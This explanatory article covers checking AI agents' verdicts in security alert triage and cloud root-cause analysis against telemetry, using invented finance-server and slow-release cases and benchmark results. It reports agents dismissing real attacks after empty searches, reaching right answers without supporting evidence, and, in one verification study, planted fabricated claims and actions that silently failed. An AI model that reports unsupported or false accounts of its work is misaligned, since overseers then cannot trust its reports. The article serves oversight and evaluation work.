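# Checking an AI agent's recommendations against telemetry and its stated reasoning before acting on them

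## What does it mean to verify an agent's recommendation before acting on it?

Verifying an AI agent's recommendation means testing both the proposed action and the claim behind it against something other than the agent's own assertions, before anyone acts. In computer operations, an agent is a system built on a large language model that plans several steps, calls tools such as log searches, and adjusts its plan based on the results. Organisations use agents to investigate security alerts and system failures. Otherwise, this work is done by a security operations centre (SOC), the team that handles an organisation's security alerts, or by the engineers on call for a cloud service. An investigation normally ends with a verdict about what is happening, such as "this alert is harmless" or "this service caused the failure", and a recommendation for what to do based on that verdict.

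Such a test relies mostly on telemetry, the machine-made records of what systems did, including logs, metrics, traces of individual requests, and network and endpoint records. A server's login record is worth consulting because the server writes it whether or not an agent ever reads it. The need for such tests grows with agents' reach. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with five partner agencies in May 2026. It described agents as increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments and listed accountability gaps among the new risks.

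### Two invented cases

Two cases, both invented, make the parts of an investigation easier to see.

In the finance-server case, a payroll administrator's account logs in to a company's finance server at 02:40 on a Tuesday. The administrator normally works office hours, so a detection rule raises an alert. The agent must recommend either closing the alert or isolating the server, which means cutting all its network connections.

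In the slow-release case, an online shop releases a new version of its payment service at 14:00. By 14:10, payments take four times as long to go through. The agent concludes that the new version is at fault and recommends undoing the release (a rollback).

The second case resembles the running example in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and cloud operations. The agent in that example first retrieves the recent changes and identifies the service's owner. It then runs a few queries chosen to tell rival explanations apart and proposes a remedy. Any change to the live system must pass checks outside the agent.

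Bilal and colleagues define the evidence trace of such an investigation as an ordered list of pairs,

$$E = ((\tau_1, y_1), \dots, (\tau_n, y_n)),$$

where $\tau_i$ is a tool call with its arguments and $y_i$ is what the call returned. For the finance server it might look like this:

| Tool call | Result |
|---|---|
| Logins by this account, past 30 days | 41 logins, all in office hours except tonight's |
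| Details of tonight's login | Correct password, through the company's remote-access service |
| Programs started on the server since 02:40 | One file-copying program |
| Outbound traffic from the server since 02:40 | 38 gigabytes to an outside storage provider |
| Schedule of approved jobs | A backup to outside storage every Tuesday night |

The agent concludes from these results that the administrator started the weekly backup by hand, and it recommends closing the alert. The text the model writes as it weighs the results and works towards this verdict is the reasoning trace. The two traces are easy to confuse because a product may display them in one scrolling window, but the right-hand column of the table came from the company's systems, while the reasoning trace came from the model whose verdict is in doubt.

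The evidence trace lists what an agent looked at, so a reviewer can see whether it looked at enough, but it does not show how the agent interpreted the results. Bilal and colleagues are therefore a little generous when they write that the trace makes an agent's reasoning inspectable.

The evidence trace is also limited as a check because the agent selects what it contains. Evidence is strictly independent only if the agent being checked did not produce it, did not select it and could not alter it. The agent did not produce the traffic record in the table, and it could not have altered the record if it can only read the logs. But it did decide which records to request and for which hours, so the record is not strictly independent. A checker (the person, program or second model that tests the verdict) who reads only the trace sees genuine records, but only the ones the agent chose.

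### Three questions for a checker

A checker can ask whether the agent's stated facts are true, whether its conclusion follows from them, and whether the proposed action is safe even if the conclusion is right. People often combine these into one question, "is the agent right?", and can then mistake a good answer to one for an answer to all three.

Questions of fact, such as whether 38 gigabytes left the server or whether the schedule lists a Tuesday backup, are the most mechanical to check. A verdict is grounded when every material claim in it is supported by a record that someone can retrieve again, so a checker can repeat the query and compare the results. Even these checks can miss errors. In the slow-release case, the agent states that the slowdown began after 14:00. If its dashboard plots ten-minute averages, the delay may have begun at 13:55, before the new version was in use. The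 central fact of the diagnosis would then be false.

An agent's verdict can be wrong even when every fact it cites is accurate. Suppose that every row of the finance-server table is correct, but the weekly backup runs under its own service account and had finished by 01:15. The agent never checked which account runs the backup or when it ended. Its conclusion does not follow from the table, because a thief copying the payroll files would have produced the same five results. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026), which describes a prototype library of defensive agents, similarly notes that a bulk transfer may be theft on one machine and a scheduled backup on another. Its remedy is to supply local facts, such as each machine's role and permitted destinations, as an explicit input separate from the agent's instructions.

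An agent can also have its facts right and draw the wrong conclusion from them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) discusses "benign triggers", alerts in which a detection rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that environment. An agent that reports an attack from the pattern alone makes this error.

In cloud operations, the question of inference arises in root cause analysis, the search for the fault that started a chain of failures. Bilal and colleagues point out that metrics are weak guides there because different failures can produce similar numbers. A slow payment service looks the same on a graph whether its new version is inefficient or the bank behind it has slowed down. They call the typical failure of a diagnosing agent "narrative drift", meaning a coherent explanation that is only loosely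 tied to the system under investigation. To guard against it, they ask for checks of contrary evidence and tests that rule out weaker explanations. For the payment service, an obvious test is to compare servers still running the old version with servers running the new one. If both are slow, the release is probably not the cause.

Even if the release is the cause, rolling it back may be a mistake. If the new version stores orders in a format that the old one cannot read, the rollback will break a shop that was only slow. Bilal and colleagues stress that an agent may find the right cause and still fail operationally, for instance because it has prepared no way to undo its own change. Whether an action is safe depends on facts about the system that the diagnosis may not have covered.

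What it means to verify a recommendation also depends on the action. Barbieri and colleagues observe that a recommendation such as "block the suspicious host" must be turned into a specific action, target and scope before it can take effect. A correct verdict of "attack" can still lead to an incomplete response. If an intruder has the payroll administrator's password, isolating the finance server stops the copying there, but the intruder can still use the password elsewhere.

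An action can also be safe even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. If the old version of the payment service still works and the new one adds nothing urgent, a mistaken rollback takes the shop a few minutes and delays a feature. An engineer might reasonably approve the rollback on thin evidence, as long as nobody treats the cause as settled afterwards.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

An agent can miss a real attack by dismissing it as harmless (a false negative), or raise a false alarm by reporting harmless activity as an attack (a false positive). These errors lead to different actions, which fail in different ways.

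If the agent wrongly closes the finance-server alert, the attack can continue undetected because, as Tsegai and colleagues note, a closed alert may receive no further review. The company may learn of the mistake only from a later alert or from the attacker. If the agent wrongly isolates the server, the morning payroll run fails, staff call the help desk, and somebody reconnects the machine. That damage can be serious, but people see it quickly and can usually trace it to the agent's action.

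The checks needed depend on the action. An isolation requires checking the facts, the inference and the safety of the action, and safety may be the hardest of the three to check. Closing an alert breaks nothing if the verdict is right, so the checks are almost entirely of the facts and the inference. If either is wrong, no visible failure will alert anyone to the mistake.

Many false alarms have a milder effect than an isolated server. The agent passes the alert to a human analyst, who spends time on it and finds nothing. Tsegai and colleagues report that analysts at operational scale process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. If 20,000 harmless alerts arrived each day, for example, an agent that wrongly escalated one in a hundred would send analysts 200 needless cases a day.

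That imbalance also makes overall accuracy a poor measure of an agent. Tsegai and colleagues tested agents on a sample of 1,247 alerts, of which 1,022 were harmless and 225 belonged to an attack. A program that closed every alert unread would have been right 82 per cent of the time but missed the entire attack. The five standard agent designs they compared did investigate, but each missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts.

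An agent does not always have to choose between the two errors. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) presents a system in which the model can return a verdict of benign, malicious or uncertain. The model is instructed to answer "benign" or "malicious" only when its confidence is high, and it can add a recommendation to investigate further to an uncertain verdict. On the finance server, "uncertain", with a recommendation to find out which account runs the backup, would have been the best answer available from the five results. However, an agent that answers "uncertain" to everything leaves all the work to the people it was meant to relieve.

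### From fixed scripts to agents

Automated response predates AI agents, and many organisations already run security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms, which act on alerts drawn from centrally collected logs. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), a SOAR platform applies predefined "playbooks" that assign actions to specific events, such as isolating the source of an event in the network. The Centre adds that these automated actions can complement human responders but do not replace them.

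Playbooks work when an event is easy to identify, but do badly when the same signal can mean several things, as a night-time login can. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a defence system with several tiers of responders. One tier, closely modelled on a playbook, failed on ambiguous behavioural signals and on attacks that persisted from one response cycle to the next. Before agents, automated analysis could take context into account, as Tsegai and colleagues explain, but it followed a fixed procedure and did not decide what else to look up when the evidence fell short. An agent can make that decision. Some designs also make the response more flexible. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a system that combines basic actions, such as ending a session or restricting an account's privileges, to suit the context instead of following a fixed template.

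This flexibility makes verification harder. With a playbook, people do most of the checking once, when they write it. An engineer proposes that ten failed logins followed by a success should lock the account, and colleagues debate whether the inference is sound and the action tolerable. After that, the main thing left to check in each case is whether the ten failures and the success occurred. With an agent, people have to check the inference and the safety of the action in every investigation, because the agent may gather different records, connect them differently and propose a different action each time. A sound investigation last month is therefore only weak evidence that tonight's is sound.

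The form of the output adds to the difficulty, because a language model produces prose by default, whereas a playbook triggers a defined command. Barbieri and colleagues warn against any system that turns free-form prose directly into network changes. Bilal and colleagues see the same danger in operations, where a misread dashboard can lead to a change that takes a service down if nothing separates interpretation from execution. These risks explain the interest in gates, which are controls outside the agent that allow or refuse a proposed action and that the agent cannot bypass.

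### Levels of automation

How much there is to verify depends on how much of the work the agent does. In their classic paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can be automated to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have a different level in each class. They propose choosing the level by considering first the consequences for human performance, then factors such as the automation's reliability and the harm its actions could cause.

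The scheme closely fits an agent's investigation. Fetching the login records is acquisition, reaching a verdict is analysis, making the recommendation is selection, and isolating the server is implementation. A company can automate acquisition and analysis almost completely and still leave implementation to a person.

Bilal and colleagues similarly rank language-model agents by whether they may read, propose or execute. The lowest level is an assistant that only retrieves and summarises. Next come an analyst that diagnoses problems, a planner that proposes changes and may carry out a limited set of them, and finally a controller that detects faults, repairs them and confirms recovery in a continuous loop. Of the 13 operational systems in their survey, one was a read-only assistant, seven were analysts and five were planners with limited powers to act. None showed broad, continuous control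 with independent assurance.

The level can also vary with the action. *AgentSOC* sends plans with a high projected impact to human analysts and lets lower-risk plans go ahead automatically. This rule is sensible for isolating servers but would work badly for closing alerts. Closing an alert disrupts nothing at the time, so the rule would let it go ahead without human review, even though mistakes in closing alerts are the hardest to notice.

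## How often are agents' verdicts wrong, and in what ways?

To measure how often an agent's verdict is wrong, researchers need cases whose true answer they know. Live operations supply few of these, because a team that closes an alert seldom learns whether it should have. Researchers therefore replay recorded attacks, or break a test system on purpose, and compare the agent's verdict with what they know happened. The error rates are often high, and they vary so much with the model, the agent's design and the choice of cases that no single figure describes agents in general.

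### Five agent designs and a replayed attack

The fullest evidence on security alerts comes from ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark Tsegai and colleagues used to compare their five agent designs. They started with public recordings of network and server activity, annotated to mark the steps of an attack. They fed these logs in time order into Wazuh, an open-source system that collects security logs and raises alerts based on detection rules. They then matched the alerts to the annotated attack steps and counted any alert without a match as harmless.

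An agent under test starts with only one alert. It can fetch related alerts, search for events involving a given user or address, count alerts over a period, and look for spikes or rare combinations. Like an analyst, it has to decide what to look for and when it has seen enough. It then dismisses the alert or escalates it to an analyst, and gives its reasons. The agent is never shown the true label.

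All five designs used the same search tools and the same model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. They differed in how they organised the work:

| Design | Procedure | Limit on tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and answers in one pass | 3 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in the light of the last result | 5 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 5 for each investigation |
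| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 10 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, did best, missing 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4 per cent). Self-Consistency missed 54.2 per cent. CoVe missed 70.2 per cent, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt. Across all five designs, the agents wrongly dismissed 602 of 1,125 attack alerts, more than half.

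False alarms were much rarer. Direct-Prompt's published scores imply that it escalated one of the 1,022 harmless alerts, and even Self-Refine escalated only 65. An analyst who reviewed only Direct-Prompt's escalations would have found nearly all of them justified and might have come to trust the agent, even though it had also closed 91 attack alerts.

Most of the attacks that some designs missed were caught by at least one other. Of the 225 attack alerts, all five designs caught 32, all five missed 26, and the remaining 167 were caught by some and missed by others. If an analyst had received every alert that at least one design escalated, they would have seen 199 of the attack alerts, along with 143 harmless ones. That is far more attacks than any single design caught, but it requires five investigations of every alert.

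### Empty searches and second thoughts

Tsegai and colleagues' transcripts of every investigation help to explain the misses. ReAct dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3 per cent when at least one did. The corresponding figures were 96.2 and 37.6 per cent for Self-Refine, and 80.0 and 27.6 per cent for Direct-Prompt.

An empty result shows only that nothing matched one particular query. Suppose the agent in the finance-server case searches for other logins from the address used at 02:40 and finds none. The payroll administrator might have logged in from a hotel, or a thief might have used a new address, so the result doesn't show who logged in.

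Closing an alert after empty searches was usually correct because most alerts were harmless. Across the five designs, investigations that retrieved nothing led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. The dismissals were right 82 per cent of the time, which is also the share of harmless alerts in the whole sample. An agent that closed an alert after finding nothing was therefore no more likely to be right than one that closed it without searching.

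The link between empty searches and wrong verdicts may not be entirely causal, because harder alerts may produce both. Still, a comparison of two designs gives some reason to think that the searches themselves matter. Direct-Prompt and ReAct both retrieved records on 120 of the attack alerts and did about equally well on those, with Direct-Prompt escalating 85 and ReAct 79. But ReAct retrieved no records far more often, and its extra searching did not improve its overall result.

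Empty searches account for only about a third of the missed attacks. In the other 391 cases, the agent retrieved at least one record and still dismissed the alert. A rule against closing an alert solely because searches came back empty would not affect those cases.

Having the agent review its verdicts did not help either. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. CoVe changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. Self-Refine made the agent more likely to flag harmless activity, raising false alarms from 8 to 65, whereas CoVe made it more likely to dismiss real attacks, reducing correct escalations from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had retrieved no new records and was reinterpreting the same material with its first answer still in view, so there was little reason to expect the second reading to be better.

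Tsegai and colleagues found that agents did not work harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though nobody may look at a closed alert again. The number of tool calls before the two kinds of verdict differed by at most 25 per cent, and four of the five designs had retrieved fewer records when they dismissed than when they escalated. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Part of this gap probably reflects the earlier finding that an agent is more likely to escalate when it turns up records. Still, none of the designs required a more complete investigation before a dismissal.

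### Limits of the ALERT-BENCH figures

The 40.4 per cent figure is based on a narrow set of attacks. All the alerts came from one four-day scenario, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules, both triggered when a web server returned a "bad request" error. Most of them recorded an attacker guessing directory names or probing a WordPress site for weaknesses. Three alerts concerned scans for open services, and two an attempt to gain administrator rights.

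Neither of those two web-server rules fired on a harmless event in the sample. A one-line filter that escalated every alert from them would therefore have caught 97.8 per cent of the attack alerts with no false alarms, far better than any of the five designs. The agents' misses look worse given that the two groups were so easy to separate. But this also means the benchmark barely tests the hard part of an analyst's job, which is to tell a harmless alert from a dangerous one when both come from the same rule. It is hard to infer from this sample how agents would do on stolen passwords or slow data theft, as in the finance-server case.

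Three of the attack alerts also had an otherwise identical log line elsewhere in the recording with the opposite label, so an agent looking only at that line could not have known the correct label. Three alerts are too few to change the overall results.

The use of GPT-4.1 is the more serious limitation, because newer models may behave quite differently. Tsegai and colleagues tested newer models only inside AIDA, their multi-agent design that separately challenges each verdict. On a smaller sample with 54 attack alerts, the open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B missed four. Gemma4 31B missed none, but its published scores imply about 31 false alarms among 246 harmless alerts. Results varied so much between models under one design that 40.4 per cent can't be taken as the rate at which today's agents miss attacks. The behaviour that produced this figure is a better guide to what a checker should look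 for, and some of it also appears in cloud operations with 2026 models.

### Finding the cause of a cloud failure

The best-known test of root cause analysis is OpenRCA, a set of 335 incidents from telecom, banking and online-market systems with over 68 gigabytes of telemetry. The agent must name the faulty component, when the fault began and why. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's own agent system on five models, all from before 2026. It got all three elements right in 3.9 per cent of incidents with the worst model and 12.5 per cent with the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists 34.9 per cent for Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6, but that score is self-reported and unverified.

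Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the test. The vendor Traversal, in *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis*, objects that selecting a labelled answer is not diagnosis when the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous. Traversal has a commercial interest in the subject, but others have found similar problems in root-cause data. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that only 348 of 542 cases screened from several sources were fit to use. Of the 542, 56 had no evidence of the fault in their telemetry and eight had contradictory labels. A simple scoring scheme would mark an agent wrong for declining to name a cause in one of those 56 cases, even though that would be the most honest answer available.

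In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) address the labelling problem by using only faults they cause themselves. They run a test application normally, then inject a fault, for instance by overloading a processor, cutting a network link or killing a program. Since they know what they broke and when, they can trace the damage forward from the cause, checking at each step how the fault reached the next service, until they arrive at the symptom that a user or an alarm would notice. They call this procedure PAVE. A person labelling an old incident has to work backward from the symptom, and several causes may fit.

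In one case from *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1*, a published subset of the benchmark, the injected fault is an overloaded processor in the search service of a hotel-booking application. Alarms appear both at the search service and at the front end, the part of the site that customers use. The case file contains the record of the injection, the verified chain from cause to symptom, and the logs, metrics and traces from before and after the fault. An agent that blames the front end has mistaken a symptom for the cause, and a reader can see from the file exactly where it went wrong.

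Fang and colleagues tested 11 models on 500 such cases. On average, the agents named the exact set of faulty services in 20.7 per cent of cases and at least one faulty service in 76.0 per cent. An agent can be partly right by listing several services of which one is faulty. An engineer may find that list useful, but a program that restarts everything on it will disturb services that were working.

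In 61.5 per cent of cases, the agents named the correct service and connected it to the symptom through a verified causal path. In another 14.5 per cent, they named a service that was at fault but did not correctly show how the fault produced the symptom. Fang and colleagues call these ungrounded diagnoses, and they made up about one in five of the partly correct answers.

Injected faults are easier to trace than real ones. A killed program leaves a sharp break in the record at a known moment, while a real outage may result from a bad setting chosen a month earlier combined with heavy traffic. The test applications are also much smaller and better documented than most companies' systems. The figures are therefore probably a better guide to how agents compare with one another, and to how often right answers lack support, than to the success rate a company should expect.

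### Which mistakes persist in stronger models?

Several groups have examined agents' investigations step by step and classified the errors. Kim and colleagues sorted the failures in their 1,675 runs into 12 types. They used another model to check each run with yes-or-no questions, and people verified the answers. A run could have more than one type of failure. The most common was misinterpretation, in 71.2 per cent of runs, where the agent retrieved data but gave a coherent explanation that the data did not support. Incomplete exploration was second, in 63.9 per cent, where the agent skipped relevant measurements or components. In 39.9 per cent of runs, the agent mistook a symptom for the cause, often by blaming the first anomaly it found.

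Some of the 12 types of mistake vary widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote faulty code for analysing the telemetry in 65.5 per cent of its runs, compared with 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate of misinterpretation hardly varied, and was at least 66.9 per cent for every model. When Kim and colleagues described the common mistakes to Claude Sonnet 4 and told it to avoid them, it acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes. Another prompt, which required an explicit hypothesis for each kind of measurement, made the agent look more widely, but it still misread what it found. Both trials covered only 70 banking tasks and the model with the lowest starting accuracy, so a better model might have benefited more from the advice.

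Kim and colleagues conclude from these uniform rates that the cause is the agent's shared design and not the individual models. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the best of the five models solves 12.5 per cent of the incidents, and all five may share a weakness that a stronger model would not have.

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to test models' reasoning in isolation. They gave six open models ready-made alerts and an explicit map of how the system's parts depend on one another, so the agents did not have to write code or dig through raw logs. They ran 48,000 simulated failure scenarios, identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure and used a model as judge to label them. Reasoning failures appeared even in this simplified setting, and some of them predicted whether the final answer would be correct. Cleaner data and better tools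 would presumably remove many of the coding and timing errors that Kim and colleagues saw, but they would not eliminate reasoning failures.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare a weaker and a stronger model more directly in *Beyond Fault Localization*. They collected 5,000 investigations of injected faults in a train-ticket application. In one part of the study, they ran the same agent on the same 500 cases, first with Qwen3.5 and then with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy in naming a faulty service rose from 79.2 to 90.0 per cent, so wrong verdicts fell from 104 to 50. They then read every failed investigation and classified its mistakes. They published the results as percentages of failed runs, which are converted to counts below.

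| Mistake | Qwen3.5 (104 failed runs) | Sonnet 4.6 (50 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compare with normal behaviour before the incident | 54 (51.9%) | 13 (26.0%) |
| Did not test a claimed link between two services | 71 (68.3%) | 27 (54.0%) |
| Did not check a suspect's resources or restarts | 66 (63.5%) | 17 (34.0%) |
| Read silence or missing data as good health | 46 (44.2%) | 15 (30.0%) |
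| Took the loudest anomaly for the cause | 34 (32.7%) | 21 (42.0%) |
| Confused the calling service with the one it called | 64 (61.5%) | 43 (86.0%) |

The stronger model made fewer mistakes of every kind. Failures to look (the first three rows) fell by 60% to 75%. Confusion between the calling and called services fell by only a third, and it appeared in 43 of the 50 verdicts that Sonnet 4.6 got wrong. In the slow-release case, an agent making this mistake would retrieve the right records and see slow calls between the payment service and the bank, but blame the payment service when the bank was slow.

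The error in the fourth row, taking a silent service for a healthy one, is much the same as the earlier error of treating an alert as harmless because a search returned nothing. A crashed service may well be silent. This error was rarer with the stronger model but still occurred.

Lu and colleagues also compare the effects of model and design more fairly, and both matter a great deal. Replacing the model halved the errors. But with the model held fixed at Qwen3.5, accuracy across nine agent designs ran from 42.6 to 79.6 per cent, and the best designs were general-purpose ones that let the agent keep investigating as evidence came in. Among the designs that search step by step, failed investigations were longer on average than successful ones, by up to 11.4 rounds, so a checker can treat a long investigation as, if anything, a sign that the agent was lost rather than thorough.

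These comparisons involve two models and one application, and models continue to improve. They suggest that a stronger model will skip fewer steps, so a larger share of its remaining errors will come from misinterpreting evidence it already has. Such errors are harder to catch by counting queries or checking off data sources, because the agent has already run the queries and consulted the sources.

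### Right answers without the evidence

A better score does not guarantee a better-supported verdict. Lu and colleagues asked each agent to report the links along which it believed the fault had spread, and compared them with the true links. If $E$ is the set of links the agent reports and $E^*$ the set of true ones, the score is

$$\text{Edge F1} = \frac{2\,|E \cap E^*|}{|E| + |E^*|}.$$

Sonnet 4.6 named a correct cause far more often than Qwen3.5, but its accounts of how the fault had spread were no more complete. On the incidents where each model named a correct cause, Sonnet 4.6's accounts averaged about 0.67 and Qwen3.5's averaged 0.66. An agent that correctly reports two links of a four-link path, and no others, scores $4/6$, or about 0.67.

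Lyu (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, found the same thing using a different method. The benchmark has 754 cases, each with a graph of the evidence needed to confirm the cause. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all of that evidence in 33.1 per cent of cases on one test application and 29.4 per cent on another. *DataTrace* (2026) describes a similar pattern in programming, reported by a study called AgentLens. The study examined coding-agent runs whose repairs had passed the tests, and found that between 0.5 and 23.2 per cent of them, depending on the model, had reached the correct repair by a chaotic or unverified process.

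An ungrounded answer can be right for reasons other than luck. An experienced engineer often recognises a fault from two or three signs and stops there, which Lyu's standard would count as incomplete. An agent may also have understood the path but reported it carelessly. Conversely, the agent in the study by Lu and colleagues did not have to support the links it reported with a query, so some correct paths may have been good guesses. The 14.5 points in OpenRCA 2.0 are therefore a rough measure of luck.

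Whether the agent reached a right answer by luck matters little to an engineer who wants a place to start looking. It does matter when the organisation uses a record of right answers to decide that the agent may act alone, because that decision assumes the agent will keep performing as it has.

The ALERT-BENCH transcripts show how that assumption can fail. The 937 correct dismissals after empty searches and the 211 missed attacks all rested on no evidence. An organisation that looked only at the agent's successes would see hundreds of sensible closures, but the way the agent reached them would not protect the organisation on a day when attacks made up half the alerts.

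Agents can also score well on cloud benchmarks by luck. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) reports that in most cases in existing public datasets, the service at fault also shows the most prominent symptom. An agent that always blamed the service with the most prominent symptom would do well on such a test, but it would fail on incidents where a fault in another service caused that symptom, which is when an engineer most needs help.

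To extend the slow-release case with invented numbers, suppose that faulty releases caused 70 of the shop's last 100 slowdowns. An agent that always blamed the newest release would have been right 70 times. Another agent, which compared servers running the old and new versions and followed the delay through the request traces, might have been right just as often, with its 30 errors spread over difficult cases. Then the shop begins trying each release on a few customers first, and faulty releases now cause only 20 slowdowns in 100. The first agent's accuracy drops to 20 per cent, and if it has permission to roll back releases, four out of five of its rollbacks will undo good ones. The second agent has no comparable reason to get worse, because its method does not depend on how common faulty releases are.

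A verdict that is right by luck can also lead to the wrong fix. Suppose the payment service is at fault because its new version opens too many database connections. An agent that has traced the delay to those connections will propose a rollback or a connection limit. One that has only guessed the right service may restart it and record the incident as solved because the delay disappears for ten minutes while the connections build up again.

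## How is a verdict checked against telemetry?

A checker splits the verdict into claims, matches each claim to a telemetry record and reruns the queries. The checker then looks for records that would refute the verdict and decides whether the search was thorough enough to support a conclusion. An analyst can follow all these steps by hand for one alert. Software can automate much of the process for every alert, but each kind of automated checker misses certain errors.

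### Splitting the verdict into claims

In the finance-server case, the agent's explanation is that the 02:40 login was a backup job, which the payroll administrator started by hand. This contains at least five claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

| Claim | Source | Expected result | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The administrator's account can start the backup | Account directory | The account has backup rights | It has payroll rights only, and the backup has its own service account |
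| The backup sends this server's data to this destination | Asset inventory | The inventory lists the storage account that received the traffic | The traffic went to a different storage account |
| A backup was running after 02:40 | Job scheduler's run history | A run started by hand at about 02:40 | The only run ended at 01:15 |
| The administrator was the person who logged in | Login history | A company laptop and second factor the account has used before | A device the account has never used |
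| The program that copied the files was the backup software | Endpoint records | The backup program, with its usual settings | A general copying tool that read only the payroll folders |

The agent had consulted the schedule of approved jobs, which lists when the backup should run, but the check in the table requires the scheduler's run history, which lists when it did run. If the backup has its own service account and finished at 01:15, as supposed earlier, the first and third claims fail, and so does the verdict. Nobody should then close the alert on the ground that a backup explains it. The failed verdict doesn't establish a theft, though, since the administrator may have copied the files for an auditor.

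The fourth row provides weaker evidence than the others. An unfamiliar device counts against the administrator, but it could be a new laptop, and a familiar device could be stolen. For some claims, no record is conclusive, and a checker should note this before running the query.

Some evidence suggests that small claims are easier to judge than whole accounts. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tests models that review an agent's steps before the agent carries them out. When the reviewer judged one step at a time, it wrongly rejected 49 per cent of the sound cases. When it judged eight together, it rejected all of them. It also rejected every faulty case at both lengths, so its verdicts on eight steps did not distinguish sound cases from faulty ones.

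Splitting a verdict into separate checks also raises the chance of rejecting a sound one. Suppose that each of five checks passes a true claim 95 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. A sound verdict then passes all five only $0.95^5$, or 77 per cent, of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proves more generally that extra checks lower both the guaranteed limit on false acceptances and the guaranteed rate at which true claims pass. With the same budget, however, a series of local checks can meet targets for both that a single check of the whole claim would miss. A checker should therefore test the claims that the verdict depends on and leave out the incidental ones.

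The claims also need precise wording. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a claim can be checked only if it specifies its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. For example, "The login was a backup job" leaves out the server, account and period. One entry in the run history can refute a more precise version: "The weekly backup of the finance server ran under the payroll administrator's account between 02:40 and 03:30 on Tuesday."

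### Running the queries again

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe a system called SAURON that checks claims one at a time. They built it to grade the work of personal-assistant agents, but the method carries over to telemetry. SAURON records each claim as an "evidence atom",

$$a = (x, t, \ell),$$

where $x$ is the claim, $t$ is the type of evidence and $\ell$ is a locator that says where the evidence is. For the finance server, $x$ might be "the backup ended at 01:15", $t$ an exact match of values, and $\ell$ the number of an entry in the scheduler's run history.

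SAURON uses the locator to fetch the original record. If the claim concerns an exact value, a program compares that value with the record. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model is given only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning cannot influence the result. SAURON rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve, and it keeps a receipt of the evidence behind each verdict.

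To test SAURON, Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in assistants' work, including fabricated claims and actions that had silently failed. The system detected 97 per cent of the faulty cases and flagged 2 per cent of the clean ones. Gandalf, a rival model-based judge, detected 74 per cent and flagged 7 per cent, even when given the agent's full trace. The gap was especially wide when an agent had tried to save a change but the saved data had stayed the same. A checker can catch that error only by comparing the agent's action with the state of the system afterwards.

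They also removed parts of SAURON to see which ones mattered. They measured performance with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls with both missed faults and false alarms. Removing access to the agent's trace lowered F1 by 0.15, while removing the checks on individual claims lowered it by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40 per cent. Access to the right records thus mattered more in this test than rechecking claims drawn from them. Rechecking helped only with claims that needed interpretation, but the sample contained few exact claims.

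On a larger set of 2,586 criteria that people had judged, SAURON disagreed with the human answer 65 times. All but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion rather than about the evidence. Loosely worded claims about an alert would probably cause similar disagreements.

Rerunning the agent's exact query tests only whether the agent reported the result correctly. If the agent searched the wrong hour, the rerun will repeat the mistake. A checker therefore also has to vary the query, for instance by widening the time window, removing a filter or searching by machine instead of by user. On the finance server, a search for jobs run by the administrator's account would return nothing, but a search for all jobs on the machine would return the backup that ended at 01:15.

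### Looking for evidence against the verdict

It helps to write down which result would refute a claim before running the query. Otherwise, a checker who sees that the backup ended at 01:15 may decide that the administrator must have restarted it, and then no result can refute the claim. *PRIME* (2026) describes a system that sets the requirements for each conclusion before the first check. Anyone who has those requirements and the recorded results can then verify the report without trusting the agent. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) includes a similar rule in a model's instructions, which list the expected support for a claim and "concrete falsifiers".

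Records also differ in how well they separate rival explanations. Let $B$ be the backup, $T$ a theft by someone with the password, and $e$ a record. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(T \mid e)}{P(B \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid T)}{P(e \mid B)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(B)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the probability of the record under theft divided by its probability under a backup. It is close to 1 for all five results in the agent's trace, because a theft would have produced them too.

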